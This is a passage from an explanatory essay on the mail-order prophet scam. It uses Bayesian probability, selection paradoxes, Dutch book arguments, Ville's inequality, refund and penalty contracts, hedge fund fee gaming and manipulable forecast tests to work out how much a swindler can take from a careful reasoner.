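The three rules also agree on a Bayes factor of *k* if she knows who she is. The city has the same residents whatever the seller does, and only one of them is her. If she forgot everything except that she had received six correct predictions, Compartmentalized Conditionalization would give a factor of 1, as if she were a newspaper reader. The coloured lights are an objection to that rule for the same reason, since a person who saw red and followed the rule would ignore the colour.

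To reproduce the cosmological dispute by post, the seller would need customers who did not exist unless their predictions came true.

### How did the evidence reach her?

The winner, her brother and the newspaper readers all know about the same six predictions, but they should draw different conclusions because they found out in different ways. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of Less Wrong, discusses this problem using a "clever arguer" who says only true things but chooses which to mention. If his listeners treated each statement as though they had come across it by chance, he could lead them to almost any conclusion.

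One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Monty Hall problem. On a game show, there is money in one of three rooms. You choose door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show you an empty room. Should you switch to door 3?

If the host always opens a door you did not choose that has no money behind it, you should switch, because door 3 will have the money two times in three. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely. If he opens a door only when you have chosen the money, you should certainly stay with door 1. You see the same empty room in each case, but the odds depend on how likely the host was to show it to you under the rule he was following.

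In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and tells you that tosses 4, 6 and 9 were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on the speaker's rule for choosing which tosses to report.

| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
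| Report tosses 4, 6 and 9, however they land | 89% |
| Pick three of the heads at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

Under the last rule, the speaker's silence about the other seven tosses means they were tails. A mail-order prophet's omissions are also informative, but only to someone who would otherwise have heard about his misses. The customer would have seen a miss in her own letters but would not have heard about one in anyone else's, so hearing of no misses there gives her no evidence that the seller is always right.

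Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss evidence one dislikes. A true statement from a biased speaker is still evidence, and its strength depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different. Calling the run of correct prophecies a selection effect without working out its probability under each hypothesis would be the same mistake.

In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that it matters when the clever arguer stops. Each good point raises the listener's confidence, but stopping lowers it, because it suggests the arguer has no more good points to make. The customer can treat the request for money similarly. A swindler can't guarantee any more free successes once his list runs out, while a genuine predictor could provide as many as she wanted. If she thinks a swindler is more likely than a genuine predictor to ask for money at that point,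 the request should lower her confidence that the seller has foresight.

### Dawid's selection paradox

The statistician Philip Dawid seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in "Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference" (1994). Suppose a researcher tests many varieties of a crop and then estimates the yield of whichever did best. Most statisticians would say the winner's result is probably too high and needs correcting. Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian makes no special correction, because her posterior is already based on all the data and is the same whether she chose the variety before or after seeing the results.

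A postal inspector who has found all 126 predictions from the first six rounds can open the winner's file first without adjusting for it, because his calculation also includes the 63 wrong predictions. Those rule out a seller who is always right. The customer has only six of the predictions, and newspaper readers have only a report, so they need to consider how that part of the record reached them.

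Selection sometimes makes no difference, even if you see only the successes. Suppose someone draws a coin from the earlier bag of ten, one of which is two-headed, and tosses it three times. If he doesn't get three heads, he puts it back and draws again. When a coin gives three heads, he shows it to you. The probability that it is the two-headed coin is about 47 percent, the same as if he had succeeded with the first coin he drew.

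Now suppose he draws one coin and keeps it, tossing it in sets of three until a set comes up all heads. He tells you only about that set. A fair coin would eventually produce one too, so the probability that the coin is two-headed is still 10 percent. The newspaper readers are in much the same position, because there is only one seller and they hear about his successful set of predictions without hearing how many other sets failed.

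Stephen Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, shows the same thing with drugs. He simulated groups of ten drugs whose true effects varied independently around a known average, and added measurement error with four times the variance of the true effects. In half the runs he picked a drug at random, and in the other half the one with the highest measured effect. In theory, the best estimate of a drug's true effect is 0.2 times its measured effect, with both expressed as differences from the average. The simulation gave 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners' results were exaggerated, but the ordinary Bayesian estimate had already corrected for that.

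The result depends on the assumption that the drugs are independent. If they are chemically related, the other drugs' results are also evidence about the winner. In another of Senn's examples, the best drug scores 3 and the rest average 1. Treating the drugs as independent gives an estimate of 2 for the best drug. If there are 100 drugs and all have the same true effect, the estimate falls to about 1. If they are only loosely related, it can rise slightly above 2. According to *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025), later studies agree that the paradox comes from priors that treat the quantities as independent.

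In a later essay, *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn describes a case closer to the newspaper story. A researcher takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them at random into ten groups, and reports only the group with the highest average. A Bayesian who knows this has to allow for the selection, because the nine unreported groups were measurements of the same drug.

The distinction also applies to incubated funds, whose failures the buyers never see. In *Notes. Week 5*, García Rasines explains a similar case, using an idea from the statistician Daniel Yekutieli. A university sees the exam grades only of the students it admits. It must correct for the missing grades to estimate the average ability at the students' school, but not to estimate the ability of each student it admitted, provided it knows how ability varies among all the students.

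Similarly, if each fund has its own manager, a buyer can take a fund's record at face value, as long as her prior reflects how rare skill is among all managers, including those whose funds never opened. If one manager ran all the funds, she has to allow for the failures. Dawid warned, in a comment that the essay's host posted for him, that selection can greatly increase the prior's effect on the conclusion. A buyer who guesses her prior from the funds on sale will overestimate how common skill is, because she leaves out the managers who failed.

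## How much could a seller take from careful Bayesians?

One commenter on *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?* suspected that the poster was really worried about a "money pump", a way of repeatedly taking money from Bayesians. Whether the scheme is a money pump depends on what counts as exploitation.

A customer with a sensible policy for dealing with strangers' predictions may still be unlucky once. She happens to receive six correct guesses and pays for a worthless seventh. The commenter compared her to someone who is struck by lightning twice. Anyone willing to pay a real prophet runs some risk of paying a fake one.

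She may also lose on average. Across many sellers, she might pay the frauds more than she gains from the genuine predictors. That depends on how common genuine predictors are, which she could be wrong about.

Or she may have accepted a set of bets that together lose her money in every outcome. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. This is the most serious of the three charges, because she could have discovered the loss by examining her own beliefs.

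### Is the scheme a Dutch book?

Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that XYZ will rise this month and 60 percent confident that it won't. A bookmaker sells her two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if XYZ rises and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not XYZ rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this kind of argument to Frank Ramsey, who used it to defend the view that degrees of belief should behave like probabilities. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of such bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose degrees of belief do behave like probabilities.

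The mail-order prophet's customer gains by buying the tip if the seller is a genuine predictor, and her evidence doesn't rule out that he is one. The seller can rule it out only because he knows that he is guessing. He profits from knowing something the customer doesn't, like a car dealer who knows that the engine is about to fail. A bookmaker needs no such knowledge to make a Dutch book, because he can work out the bets from the customer's beliefs alone.

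Philosophers disagree about how much the bookmaker's knowledge matters. Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that a Dutch book doesn't show someone to be irrational if the bookmaker needs information that she lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that what matters is whether her loss depends on facts that could have been otherwise. On either view, the prophet's scheme doesn't show that his buyer is irrational, because he needs to know that he is a fraud, which she doesn't know, and she loses only because he is one.

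The seller is certain to find a winner whatever XYZ does because he deals with many people who have seen different evidence, so his certainty doesn't mean he has a Dutch book against any one of them. If one person is 60 percent confident that XYZ will rise and her neighbour is 60 percent confident that it won't, a bookmaker can sell each of them a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if they are right and be sure of making 20 cents, even if neither of them has made a mistake.

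### Would she be safer ignoring the letters?

If Bayes' rule makes her more confident in a fraud, she might decide to stop following it. David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument against that too, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. Its bets are diachronic, meaning that the bookmaker offers them at different times.

A bag holds one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws one at random and is about to toss it. If it lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is the two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose our customer plans to ignore the toss and stay at 1/2. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair.

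| Ticket | Probability that it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $24 if the coin is two-headed and lands heads | 1/2 | $12 |
| $16 if the coin lands tails | 1/4 | $4 |
| $4 if the coin lands heads | 3/4 | $3 |

She has spent $19. If the coin lands tails, she gets $16. If it lands heads, she gets $4 from the third ticket, and the bookmaker offers to buy back the first one for $12. She still thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the coin is two-headed, so she accepts and again gets $16. She loses $3 either way.

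Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this works only if she has committed to a particular way of breaking the rule. If she has no fixed plan, the bookmaker doesn't know which bets to offer. But the bookmaker can exploit in the same way a customer who regards correct predictions as evidence of foresight and has firmly decided to ignore them.

Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987. As Rescorla summarises it in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, no diachronic Dutch book is possible against someone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and who updates them by Bayes' rule. Rescorla also notes that philosophers have grown sceptical of using these theorems to show what people ought to believe, because being open to a guaranteed loss is a practical defect but not obviously a defect in the beliefs themselves.

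Skyrms's result means that no seller can arrange his mailings so that a strict Bayesian loses in every outcome, but she can still lose on average. For example, someone who starts out 99 percent sure that every letter comes from a prophet can lose her savings to the seller while following Bayes' rule perfectly.

### The most he can take per name

Another commenter on *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?* said that when the prophet starts asking for money, the question to ask is "How much?" Suppose that a customer would pay up to *V* for a tip if she were certain that the seller had foresight, and that a guess is worth nothing to her. If she now gives foresight a probability of *q*, she will pay at most *qV*.

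Let *p* be her prior for a genuine predictor. If luck is the only other explanation she considers, each correct prediction doubles the odds of foresight, so after *n* of them

*q* / (1 − *q*) = 2ⁿ × *p* / (1 − *p*)

But each prediction also costs the seller half his list, so only one in 2ⁿ of the people he first wrote to is still receiving letters. His takings per name on the original list are therefore at most *qV* / 2ⁿ. Substituting from the formula for the odds gives

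takings per name = *V* × (1 − *q*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Since 1 − *q* is never more than 1, he can take at most *pV* / (1 − *p*) per name. If her prior is one in a million and a genuine tip is worth $10,000, that limit is about one cent.

| Correct predictions before he asks | Most she will pay | Share of the list still receiving letters | Takings per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cent | All | 1 cent |
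| 6 | 64 cents | 1 in 64 | 1 cent |
| 10 | $10.23 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 cent |
| 20 | $5,119 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.49 cents |
| 30 | $9,991 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.0009 cents |

The free predictions don't increase the seller's total takings. He just collects the money from fewer people, taking 64 cents from one customer instead of one cent from each of 64. The most he can take per name is *pV*, slightly less than the general bound, and he gets it by asking everyone for a cent at the outset. Long runs of predictions earn him less, because his list keeps halving while a customer's confidence cannot rise above 100 percent.

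A cent per name doesn't cover postage. Merrill (2026) reports that in May 2026 American regulators approved a price of 82 cents for a one-ounce letter, starting 12 July, and the U.S. Postal Service (2026) planned to charge 65 cents for a postcard. With 64 names, the seller would send 126 free letters, spend $103.32 on stamps, and then sell the seventh prediction for 64 cents. To break even on the same mailing, he would need a customer whose prior for foresight was at least about 1 in 6,100.

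The bound makes her an unprofitable customer for a swindler who uses the post, but not for one who uses email. According to AWS's *Amazon SES pricing*, the company's bulk service charges 16 cents per thousand messages, so 126 emails cost two cents. If everyone on the list reads them and reasons as she does, the seller makes a profit of about 62 cents on every 64 names.

The seller may want something other than a fee. The same commenter suggested asking how much the customer's belief is worth to the prophet, and in Ferry's story Cristiani steers his victim into buying shares in a mine. The bound applies to investments as well as fees, because she will pay at most *qV* for shares that will be worth *V* if he is genuine and nothing otherwise.

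He could also try to raise *V*. A tip worth $10 million would raise the bound from one cent to $10, and a large enough promise would make the bound useless, as would prophecies too vague to fail. The calculation also assumes that she pays in advance, so she needs a different one if she pays only when the prophecy comes true.

### What if her prior is wrong?

Suppose a million sellers write to her over her lifetime. One is a genuine predictor and the rest are guessing. After six predictions, the genuine predictor and about 15,625 of the guessers will have perfect records. If she pays each of them 64 cents, the most she is willing to pay, she spends about $10,000. The genuine tip is worth $10,000, so she breaks even. At any lower price she makes a profit, even though she buys thousands of worthless tips.

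Now suppose genuine predictors are a hundred times rarer than she thinks. She still spends $10,000 on every million sellers but gets back only $100 on average. She is exploited in the sense that she loses money on average, but the loss is only about a cent per seller.

The trusting customer, whose prior is one in a hundred, fares much worse. After six correct predictions she is 39 percent confident and will pay up to $3,926 for the seventh. The seller has spent $103.32 on stamps, so he makes about $3,800 from each list of 64 such people. If there are no genuine predictors, he can repeat this with new lists for as long as he can find such customers.

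Both customers follow Bayes' rule equally well, and differ only in their priors.

Even a customer with a low prior can lose more to a kind of fraud she considers rare. The earlier customer gave one chance in a thousand to a trick that works one time in ten. After twenty correct predictions, she is 0.98 percent confident of foresight, so she will pay $98. Since a tenth of the trickster's customers see such a run, he takes $9.80 per name, nearly a thousand times as much as the guesser could take.

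In general, a particular kind of fraud can take at most *pV* divided by her prior for that kind of fraud. Here that limit is $10. Sellers without foresight can still take no more than one cent on average, because she expects only one in a thousand of them to have this trick. If the trick is more common than that, she will lose more. For any one customer, a swindler who halves his list is no different from a guesser, so the one-cent limit applies to him too.

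### Can he do better by choosing his moment?

So far the seller has decided in advance how many free predictions to send. He could instead keep sending them until a customer seems convinced, but a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how often this can succeed.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never risks more than he has. The probability that he ever reaches $100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how long he plays or how he decides when to stop. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin. Mathematicians now call it Ville's inequality.

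The customer's odds behave like the gambler's money. If the seller is guessing, each prediction is equally likely to double the odds she gives to foresight or reduce them to zero, so on average they stay the same. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves more generally that when one hypothesis is true, the odds of a false rival neither rise nor fall on average. Ville's inequality then applies, so a guesser has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever multiplying her odds by a million.

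The exact chance is 1 in 1,048,576, because her odds double each time and so jump from about 524,000 times their starting value to 1,048,576 times. Ville's inequality leaves out this overshoot past a million. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an equation that accounts for the whole gap between the bound and the true probability.

*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality does not by itself justify changing the experiment partway through. A seller might do this by switching from stocks to boxing matches, where he can predict upsets. Suppose a boxer has a 10 percent chance of winning, and the seller tells half his list that the boxer will win and the other half that he will lose. If the boxer wins, the first half's odds that the seller has foresight rise tenfold. Since only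 half the list saw a correct prediction, the seller can take about five times as much per original name as before. If the boxer loses, the other half saw a correct but easy prediction, so their odds rise by only 11 percent, and the seller can take only about 0.56 times as much. The average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56, or about 1, so switching makes his income more variable but no higher on average. He can beat that average only if he has a little foresight, in the form of knowing more about boxing than his customers do.

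The statistician D. Kerridge proved a closely related result in 1963 about how often Bayesian reasoning leads people badly astray. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, gives a short proof. Suppose that a hypothesis is true. The probability that someone will stop collecting evidence at a point where her posterior for it is below *x* is at most

*x* / (1 − *x*) × the prior odds against the true hypothesis

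The customer with a prior of one in a million shows why. For a series of letters to leave her at least 99 percent sure of foresight, it must be at least 99 million times as probable if the seller has foresight as it is if he is guessing. The probabilities of all such series add up to at most 1 if he has foresight, so they add up to at most 1 in 99 million if he is guessing. In the letters example, she needs 27 correct predictions to become that confident, and a guesser has a 1 in 134 million chance of making them.

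Fowlie contrasts this with p-values, which many researchers use to judge whether a result could be due to chance. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the p-value is small enough will eventually succeed, even if there is no real effect. But a seller who keeps writing to one Bayesian until she believes in him will usually fail, because his first wrong prediction rules out perfect foresight.

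In 1996, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld found conditions under which an investigator cannot reason "to a foregone conclusion" by designing an experiment that is certain to make a hypothesis look more probable. The seller can't do this to our customer because, before the letters arrive, her prior must equal the average of the posteriors she might end up with, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. So if she knew that a series of letters was certain to convince her, she would have to be convinced already.

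Their result depends on countable additivity, the assumption that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up in the ordinary way. Some statisticians use "improper" priors, whose total probability is infinite, and these can allow a foregone conclusion. A customer weighing a few explanations for a few dozen letters doesn't need an improper prior.

These theorems limit the chance of misleading any one person, and the swindler gets around that limit by writing to many. But the theorems still imply that he must start with at least a million names to be sure of finding one customer whose odds have risen by a factor of a million.

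### What if he writes to everyone on Earth?

Even a swindler who wrote to every person alive could not guarantee anyone a run of more than 32 correct predictions. Guaranteeing a run of 32 takes 2³² names, or about 4.3 billion. A run of 33 would take about 8.6 billion, more than the 8.2 billion people that the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected for July 2026.

A longer run could still happen by luck, but if he kept going with all 8.2 billion people, the chance that anybody saw 40 correct predictions would be less than 1 percent.

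The limit doesn't stop the winner from being misled, but misleading her would cost the seller far more than she would pay him. After 32 correct predictions, a customer with a prior of one in a million is 99.98 percent sure that he has foresight, if luck is the only other explanation she considers. To produce her, the seller would have to start with 4.3 billion names and send nearly 8.6 billion free predictions. That would cost about $7 billion in stamps, or more than $900,000 by email, even if every email went at the lowest bulk rate of 11 cents per thousand. She would then pay him slightly less than $10,000.

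### The hundred-and-first seller

A single swindler can take only a limited amount from her, but there may be many swindlers. The commenter who raised the money pump argued that each fraud would make the next one harder. After learning that the first hundred strangers who wrote to her were frauds, she wouldn't open a letter from the hundred-and-first.

How quickly she learns depends on how firmly she held her original opinion. Suppose a beta distribution describes her uncertainty about what fraction of sellers are genuine. A Beta(1,99) prior has an average of 1 in 100, and she revises it as though she had already met one genuine predictor and 99 frauds. After *m* more exposed frauds, the probability that the next seller is genuine is 1 / (100 + *m*). A hundred frauds halve it to 1 in 200, and 900 reduce it to 1 in 1,000.

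On these figures, the commenter was too optimistic about the hundred-and-first letter. But a customer with the same starting estimate and much less confidence in it would learn faster. If she had a Beta(0.01,0.99) prior, a hundred frauds would lower her estimate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

She learns most of these lessons without paying. If the sellers are guessing, and each sends six predictions before asking for money, 63 out of 64 will get at least one wrong.

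Each fraud who writes to her can take at most *pV* on average, and *p* falls as she learns. With the Beta(1,99) prior and a $10,000 tip, her average loss is at most $10,000/100 on the first seller, $10,000/101 on the second, and so on. These maximum losses shrink, but their sum grows without limit as more frauds write to her, although very slowly.

She can avoid this by allowing that there may be no genuine predictors. Suppose she gives that possibility an even chance, and otherwise expects about 1 seller in 50 to be genuine, with a Beta(1,49) prior. Her initial probability that the first seller is genuine is again 1 in 100, but now each exposed fraud also makes it more likely that all sellers are frauds.

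| Frauds exposed so far | Next seller genuine, Beta(1,99) prior | Average total loss, at most | Next seller genuine, if there may be none | Average total loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | $0 | 1 in 100 | $0 |
| 100 | 1 in 200 | $7,000 | 1 in 606 | $4,100 |
| 900 | 1 in 1,000 | $23,100 | 1 in 19,300 | $6,400 |
| 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | $46,100 | 1 in 2 million | $6,900 |

In the second case, her average loss never exceeds about $6,900, even if frauds write to her for ever. More generally, if she starts with a probability *e* that no seller is genuine, and none is, all the sellers together can take at most *V* × (1 − *e*) / *e* from her on average. This is the single-seller bound applied to all the sellers as a group. If *e* is 90 percent, the limit is about $1,100.

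The Beta(1,99) prior has no such limit because it assigns zero probability to there being no genuine predictors. However rare she comes to think they are, she remains certain that if enough strangers write to her, one of them will be a genuine predictor.

Postage would eventually stop the swindlers, even with that prior. After about 12,100 had been exposed, the next swindler could expect to take less from her than the price of a stamp. By then she might have lost about $48,000. With email, her losses could continue through tens of millions of swindlers.

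All this assumes that the sellers keep approaching the same person, and that she learns each one was a fraud before the next one writes. If a swindler moves to a new town, his customers there won't know about his earlier frauds unless the victims tell them.

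## What if the customer pays only when the prophecy comes true?

A seller offers to predict a baby's sex for $100 and promises a full refund if he is wrong. He has no way of knowing, so he guesses. About half his guesses are right, so he earns an average of $50 per customer even if he honours every refund.

In *A Story about a Scam*, Khovanova asked her students why nobody had ever complained about a psychic who predicted babies' sexes before ultrasound existed. They suggested that the psychic charged only when she was right. In the story behind the puzzle, she secretly wrote the opposite of each prediction in a journal and showed it to anyone who came back to complain.

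Companies have sold such predictions with a money-back guarantee. BioEdge's *PROMISES, PROMISES* describes one example, a $275 home test called Baby Gender Mentor. Sixteen women sued the manufacturer, alleging that the test had failed and that the company had refused to honour the guarantee.

The limit on what a seller can take from a careful Bayesian assumed that she pays in advance. Suppose instead that she pays *F* only if the prediction is right. As before, she gives foresight a probability of *q*, and a tip is worth *V* to her if the seller is genuine and nothing if he is guessing. She will certainly have to pay a genuine predictor, but will pay a guesser only half the time, so she expects to pay *F* × (1 + *q*) / 2. The most she should agree to is therefore

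*F* = 2*qV* / (1 + *q*)

If *q* is one in a million and *V* is $10,000, the guarantee raises the price she will agree to pay from about one cent to about two. A guesser collects the two cents only half the time, so he still averages about one cent.

### A fifth of the winnings

A customer who pays only when the seller is right can still lose money. Suppose a tipster asks for 20 percent of her winnings, and she bets $100 at even odds on his advice. If she wins, she gets $100 and gives him $20. If she loses, he charges nothing, but she is still down $100. When he is guessing, she loses an average of $10 per bet, and he gains it. She would make money only if he were right more than five times in nine.

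The seller can earn more by recommending long shots. If a customer bets $100 at nine to one on a horse with a one in ten chance, she wins $900 if the horse wins and owes him 20% of that, or $180, so he earns $18 on average. He also earns more if he persuades her to bet more. And if he gives two customers opposite tips on an even $100 bet, he is sure to collect $20 from one of them.

### Is a guarantee a sign of skill?

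A guesser may offer a refund too, so the offer doesn't prove that a seller can predict. Refunds cost a genuine predictor nothing and cost a guesser half his takings, but the guesser would rather average $50 from a customer than lose the sale. He gains from offering refunds whenever they more than double his sales.

The offer is evidence of foresight only if genuine predictors make it more often than guessers do. If every genuine predictor offers a refund and nine in ten guessers do, the offer multiplies the odds of foresight by 10/9, raising a prior of one in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Quackometer, a website about dubious medical claims, treats a money-back guarantee on a baby-sex test as a warning sign. That would be right if guessers offered guarantees more often than honest laboratories, which could publish evidence of their tests' accuracy instead.

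A seller who is only guessing can still profit even if she adds some compensation to the refund. In NRICH's *Boy or Girl?*, a puzzle for schools, a witch charges £100 to predict a baby's sex and pays back £150 if she is wrong. After 100 births, she can expect to have kept £5,000 from correct guesses and paid £2,500 in compensation for wrong ones, for a profit of £2,500.

### Making the seller pay for his misses

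To keep guessers out, the customer has to set the penalty for a miss at least as high as the fee for a hit. Here is how much the seller would earn per prediction with a $100 fee and various penalties.

| Penalty for a miss, on top of the refund | Average earnings if he guesses | Average earnings if he is right 80% of the time | Accuracy he needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $80 | None |
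| $50 | $25 | $70 | 33% |
| $100 | $0 | $60 | 50% |
| $150 | −$25 | $50 | 60% |
| $300 | −$100 | $20 | 75% |

With a $100 penalty, a guesser makes nothing on average, while someone who is right 80 percent of the time makes $60. A slightly higher penalty gives the guesser a reason to stay away. In general, if the fee is *F* and the penalty is *D*, the seller needs to be right more than *D* / (*F* + *D*) of the time to make a profit. Sending opposite predictions to two halves of a list doesn't help him, because he has to pay one half everything he collects from the other.

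The customer must be able to collect the penalty. Raymond Dennison, the tipster who promised refunds and paid none, would have promised a penalty just as readily. The customer could insist that the seller leave the money with someone they both trust.

The customer also needs to know how often a guesser would be right. If it rains one day in ten, anyone can be right 90 percent of the time by always predicting a dry day. The penalty has to be more than nine times the fee to deter that person. This is a serious problem in finance, where a fund manager can choose bets that he will probably win.

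### Oz's hedge fund

Hedge funds are investment pools whose managers typically take up to 2 percent of the money each year, plus 20 percent of any returns above an agreed benchmark. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, imagine an unskilled manager called Oz who raises $100 million. He picks an event with a 10 percent chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, and sells options that pay $1 million each if it happens. He sells 111 of them at their fair price of $100,000 each, which brings in about $11 million, and puts the total of $111 million into government bonds that pay 4 percent.

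Nine times in ten, the event doesn't happen and Oz owes the buyers nothing. The fund is now worth $115.5 million, so he seems to have beaten the bonds by more than 11 percentage points. One time in ten, he has to pay out $111 million, which leaves his investors with about $4.5 million. On average they would have done about as well buying bonds, and they also have to pay his fees. Oz has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without a crash, and he can expect to earn more than $19 million in that time.

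Foster and Young proved that an unskilled manager can aim for any record in this way. If he wants the fund to grow to *x* times what the benchmark would have produced, he can succeed with probability 1/*x*, the highest that Ville's inequality allows. The table shows his chance of keeping up a fake record.

| Gain over the benchmark each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
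| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

An investor who suspects this trick should learn very little from a good record. Even if a skilled manager were certain to beat the benchmark by 5 percent a year for ten years, he would be only about 1.6 times as likely to do so as a manager using Oz's method. By comparison, ten correct predictions about XYZ multiply the odds of foresight over luck by 1,024.

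Delaying the manager's pay doesn't solve the problem. Suppose he gets nothing for ten years and then a fifth of the fund's return above the benchmark. If the benchmark doubles in that time, a manager who fakes a 3 percent yearly gain over it on $100 million has a 74 percent chance of earning $13.8 million. Making him invest his own money in the fund doesn't solve the problem either, because he can make private bets that cancel out his share of any losses.

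Foster and Young thought penalties were the best remedy in theory, but found that they fail too. Suppose the manager has to put down a deposit of $10 million, which he loses if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 3 percent a year could invest that money himself and earn $3.4 million more than the benchmark, so he won't take the job unless it pays more than that. An unskilled manager who fakes the same record has a 74 percent chance of collecting the fee and a 26 percent chance of losing the deposit, so he also breaks even at a fee of $3.4 million. Any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who care only about their average earnings will therefore keep out skilled ones too.

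This reasoning also undermines the $100 penalty when the seller is predicting stocks. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time could bet his $100 deposit at even odds and make $60 on average, the same as under the contract. If the fee is lower than the penalty, he would rather bet, and if it is higher, guessers will want the job too. The penalty works better for predicting babies' sexes, because he has no market to bet in, and it can work for stocks if he has more money than he can find bets for.

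*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the version of this work published in 2010, concludes that no payment scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using only their returns. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies, which in Oz's case would reveal the 111 options.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

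A customer could test the seller's forecasts instead of relying on the contract. This is harder when the forecasts are probabilities, because one dry day doesn't prove that a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain was wrong.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe an easily cheated test that compares the average forecast with the proportion of rainy days. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can start by saying 50 percent. He then says 100 percent whenever the number of rainy days exceeds the sum of his forecasts, and 0 percent whenever it is less. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 1,000 days the averages agree to within 0.05 percentage points.

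Calibration is a more demanding test. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when he says 70 percent, and similarly for every other number he uses. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone with no knowledge of the weather can pass this test too, as long as he chooses his forecasts partly at random.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The forecaster's loss is the squared gap between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain on the days he gave that forecast, averaged over all days.

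Suppose the opponent has to reveal his strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest percent. In a long enough game, the forecaster's loss will be close to zero. The minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, a player who can randomise does as well on average by committing to a strategy first as by responding to the other player's. So the forecaster has a random strategy that works against any weather, even if he doesn't know the opponent's strategy. He needs the randomness because an opponent who could foresee each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise.

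In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended this to any test that gives a verdict in finite time and rarely fails a true expert. If an expert who knows the true probabilities would pass at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are, an ignorant forecaster can also pass at least 95 percent of the time, whatever happens.

Pomatto's *Testable forecasts* (2021) gives an example that doesn't need the minimax theorem. The tester has her own probabilities, and the forecaster passes if he gave the actual outcome a higher probability than she did. Suppose she thinks the 64 possible sequences of rises and falls in XYZ over six months are equally likely. The forecaster picks one at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/63. He fails only if the sequence he picked comes up, so he has a 63 in 64 chance of passing.

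A Bayesian customer would raise her odds that he knows something by less than 2 percent, because what happened was only 64/63 times as probable on his forecast as on hers. The theorems concern pass-or-fail tests, whereas Bayes' rule also takes account of how well he did.

She could make the test stricter by requiring his forecast to do 20 times as well as hers. If her probabilities are correct, no forecaster has more than a 1 in 20 chance of passing. But this test doesn't meet Sandroni's condition, because an expert who knew her probabilities were correct, and said so, would fail it. She can catch more pretenders if she is willing to reject experts who have little to add to what she already believes.

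Pomatto shows more generally that a test can work if the tester already knows enough to restrict which forecasts are allowed. The mail-order prophet accepts a very tight restriction by naming a single sequence with certainty.

Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can also pass tests with no time limit, as long as the tests rarely fail a true expert and judge him only on his forecasts for the data observed so far. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg's 2006 test avoids this problem by making the forecaster hand over a complete theory at the start, including predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". The tester can then reject the theory partly because of what it predicts for situations that haven't arisen. Dekel and Feinberg's proof used the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets, but Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed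 a test that doesn't need it. A customer can't use either test on a seller who will predict only the next month.

The ignorant forecaster also needs to know which test he will face, or at least the odds of each. According to *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), he can cheat any one of the tests that use only the forecasts actually made, but not all at once.

### Fines and rival experts

These results also apply to some contracts with fines. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, discuss an example from a 2011 paper by Olszewski and Sandroni. An expert gets a fee for naming a colour that won't be drawn from an urn, and pays a fine if that colour is drawn. If the urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, even someone who knows its contents will be wrong half the time. A fee high enough to attract him will also attract someone who names a colour at random, because a random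 guess is also wrong half the time, whatever is in the urn.

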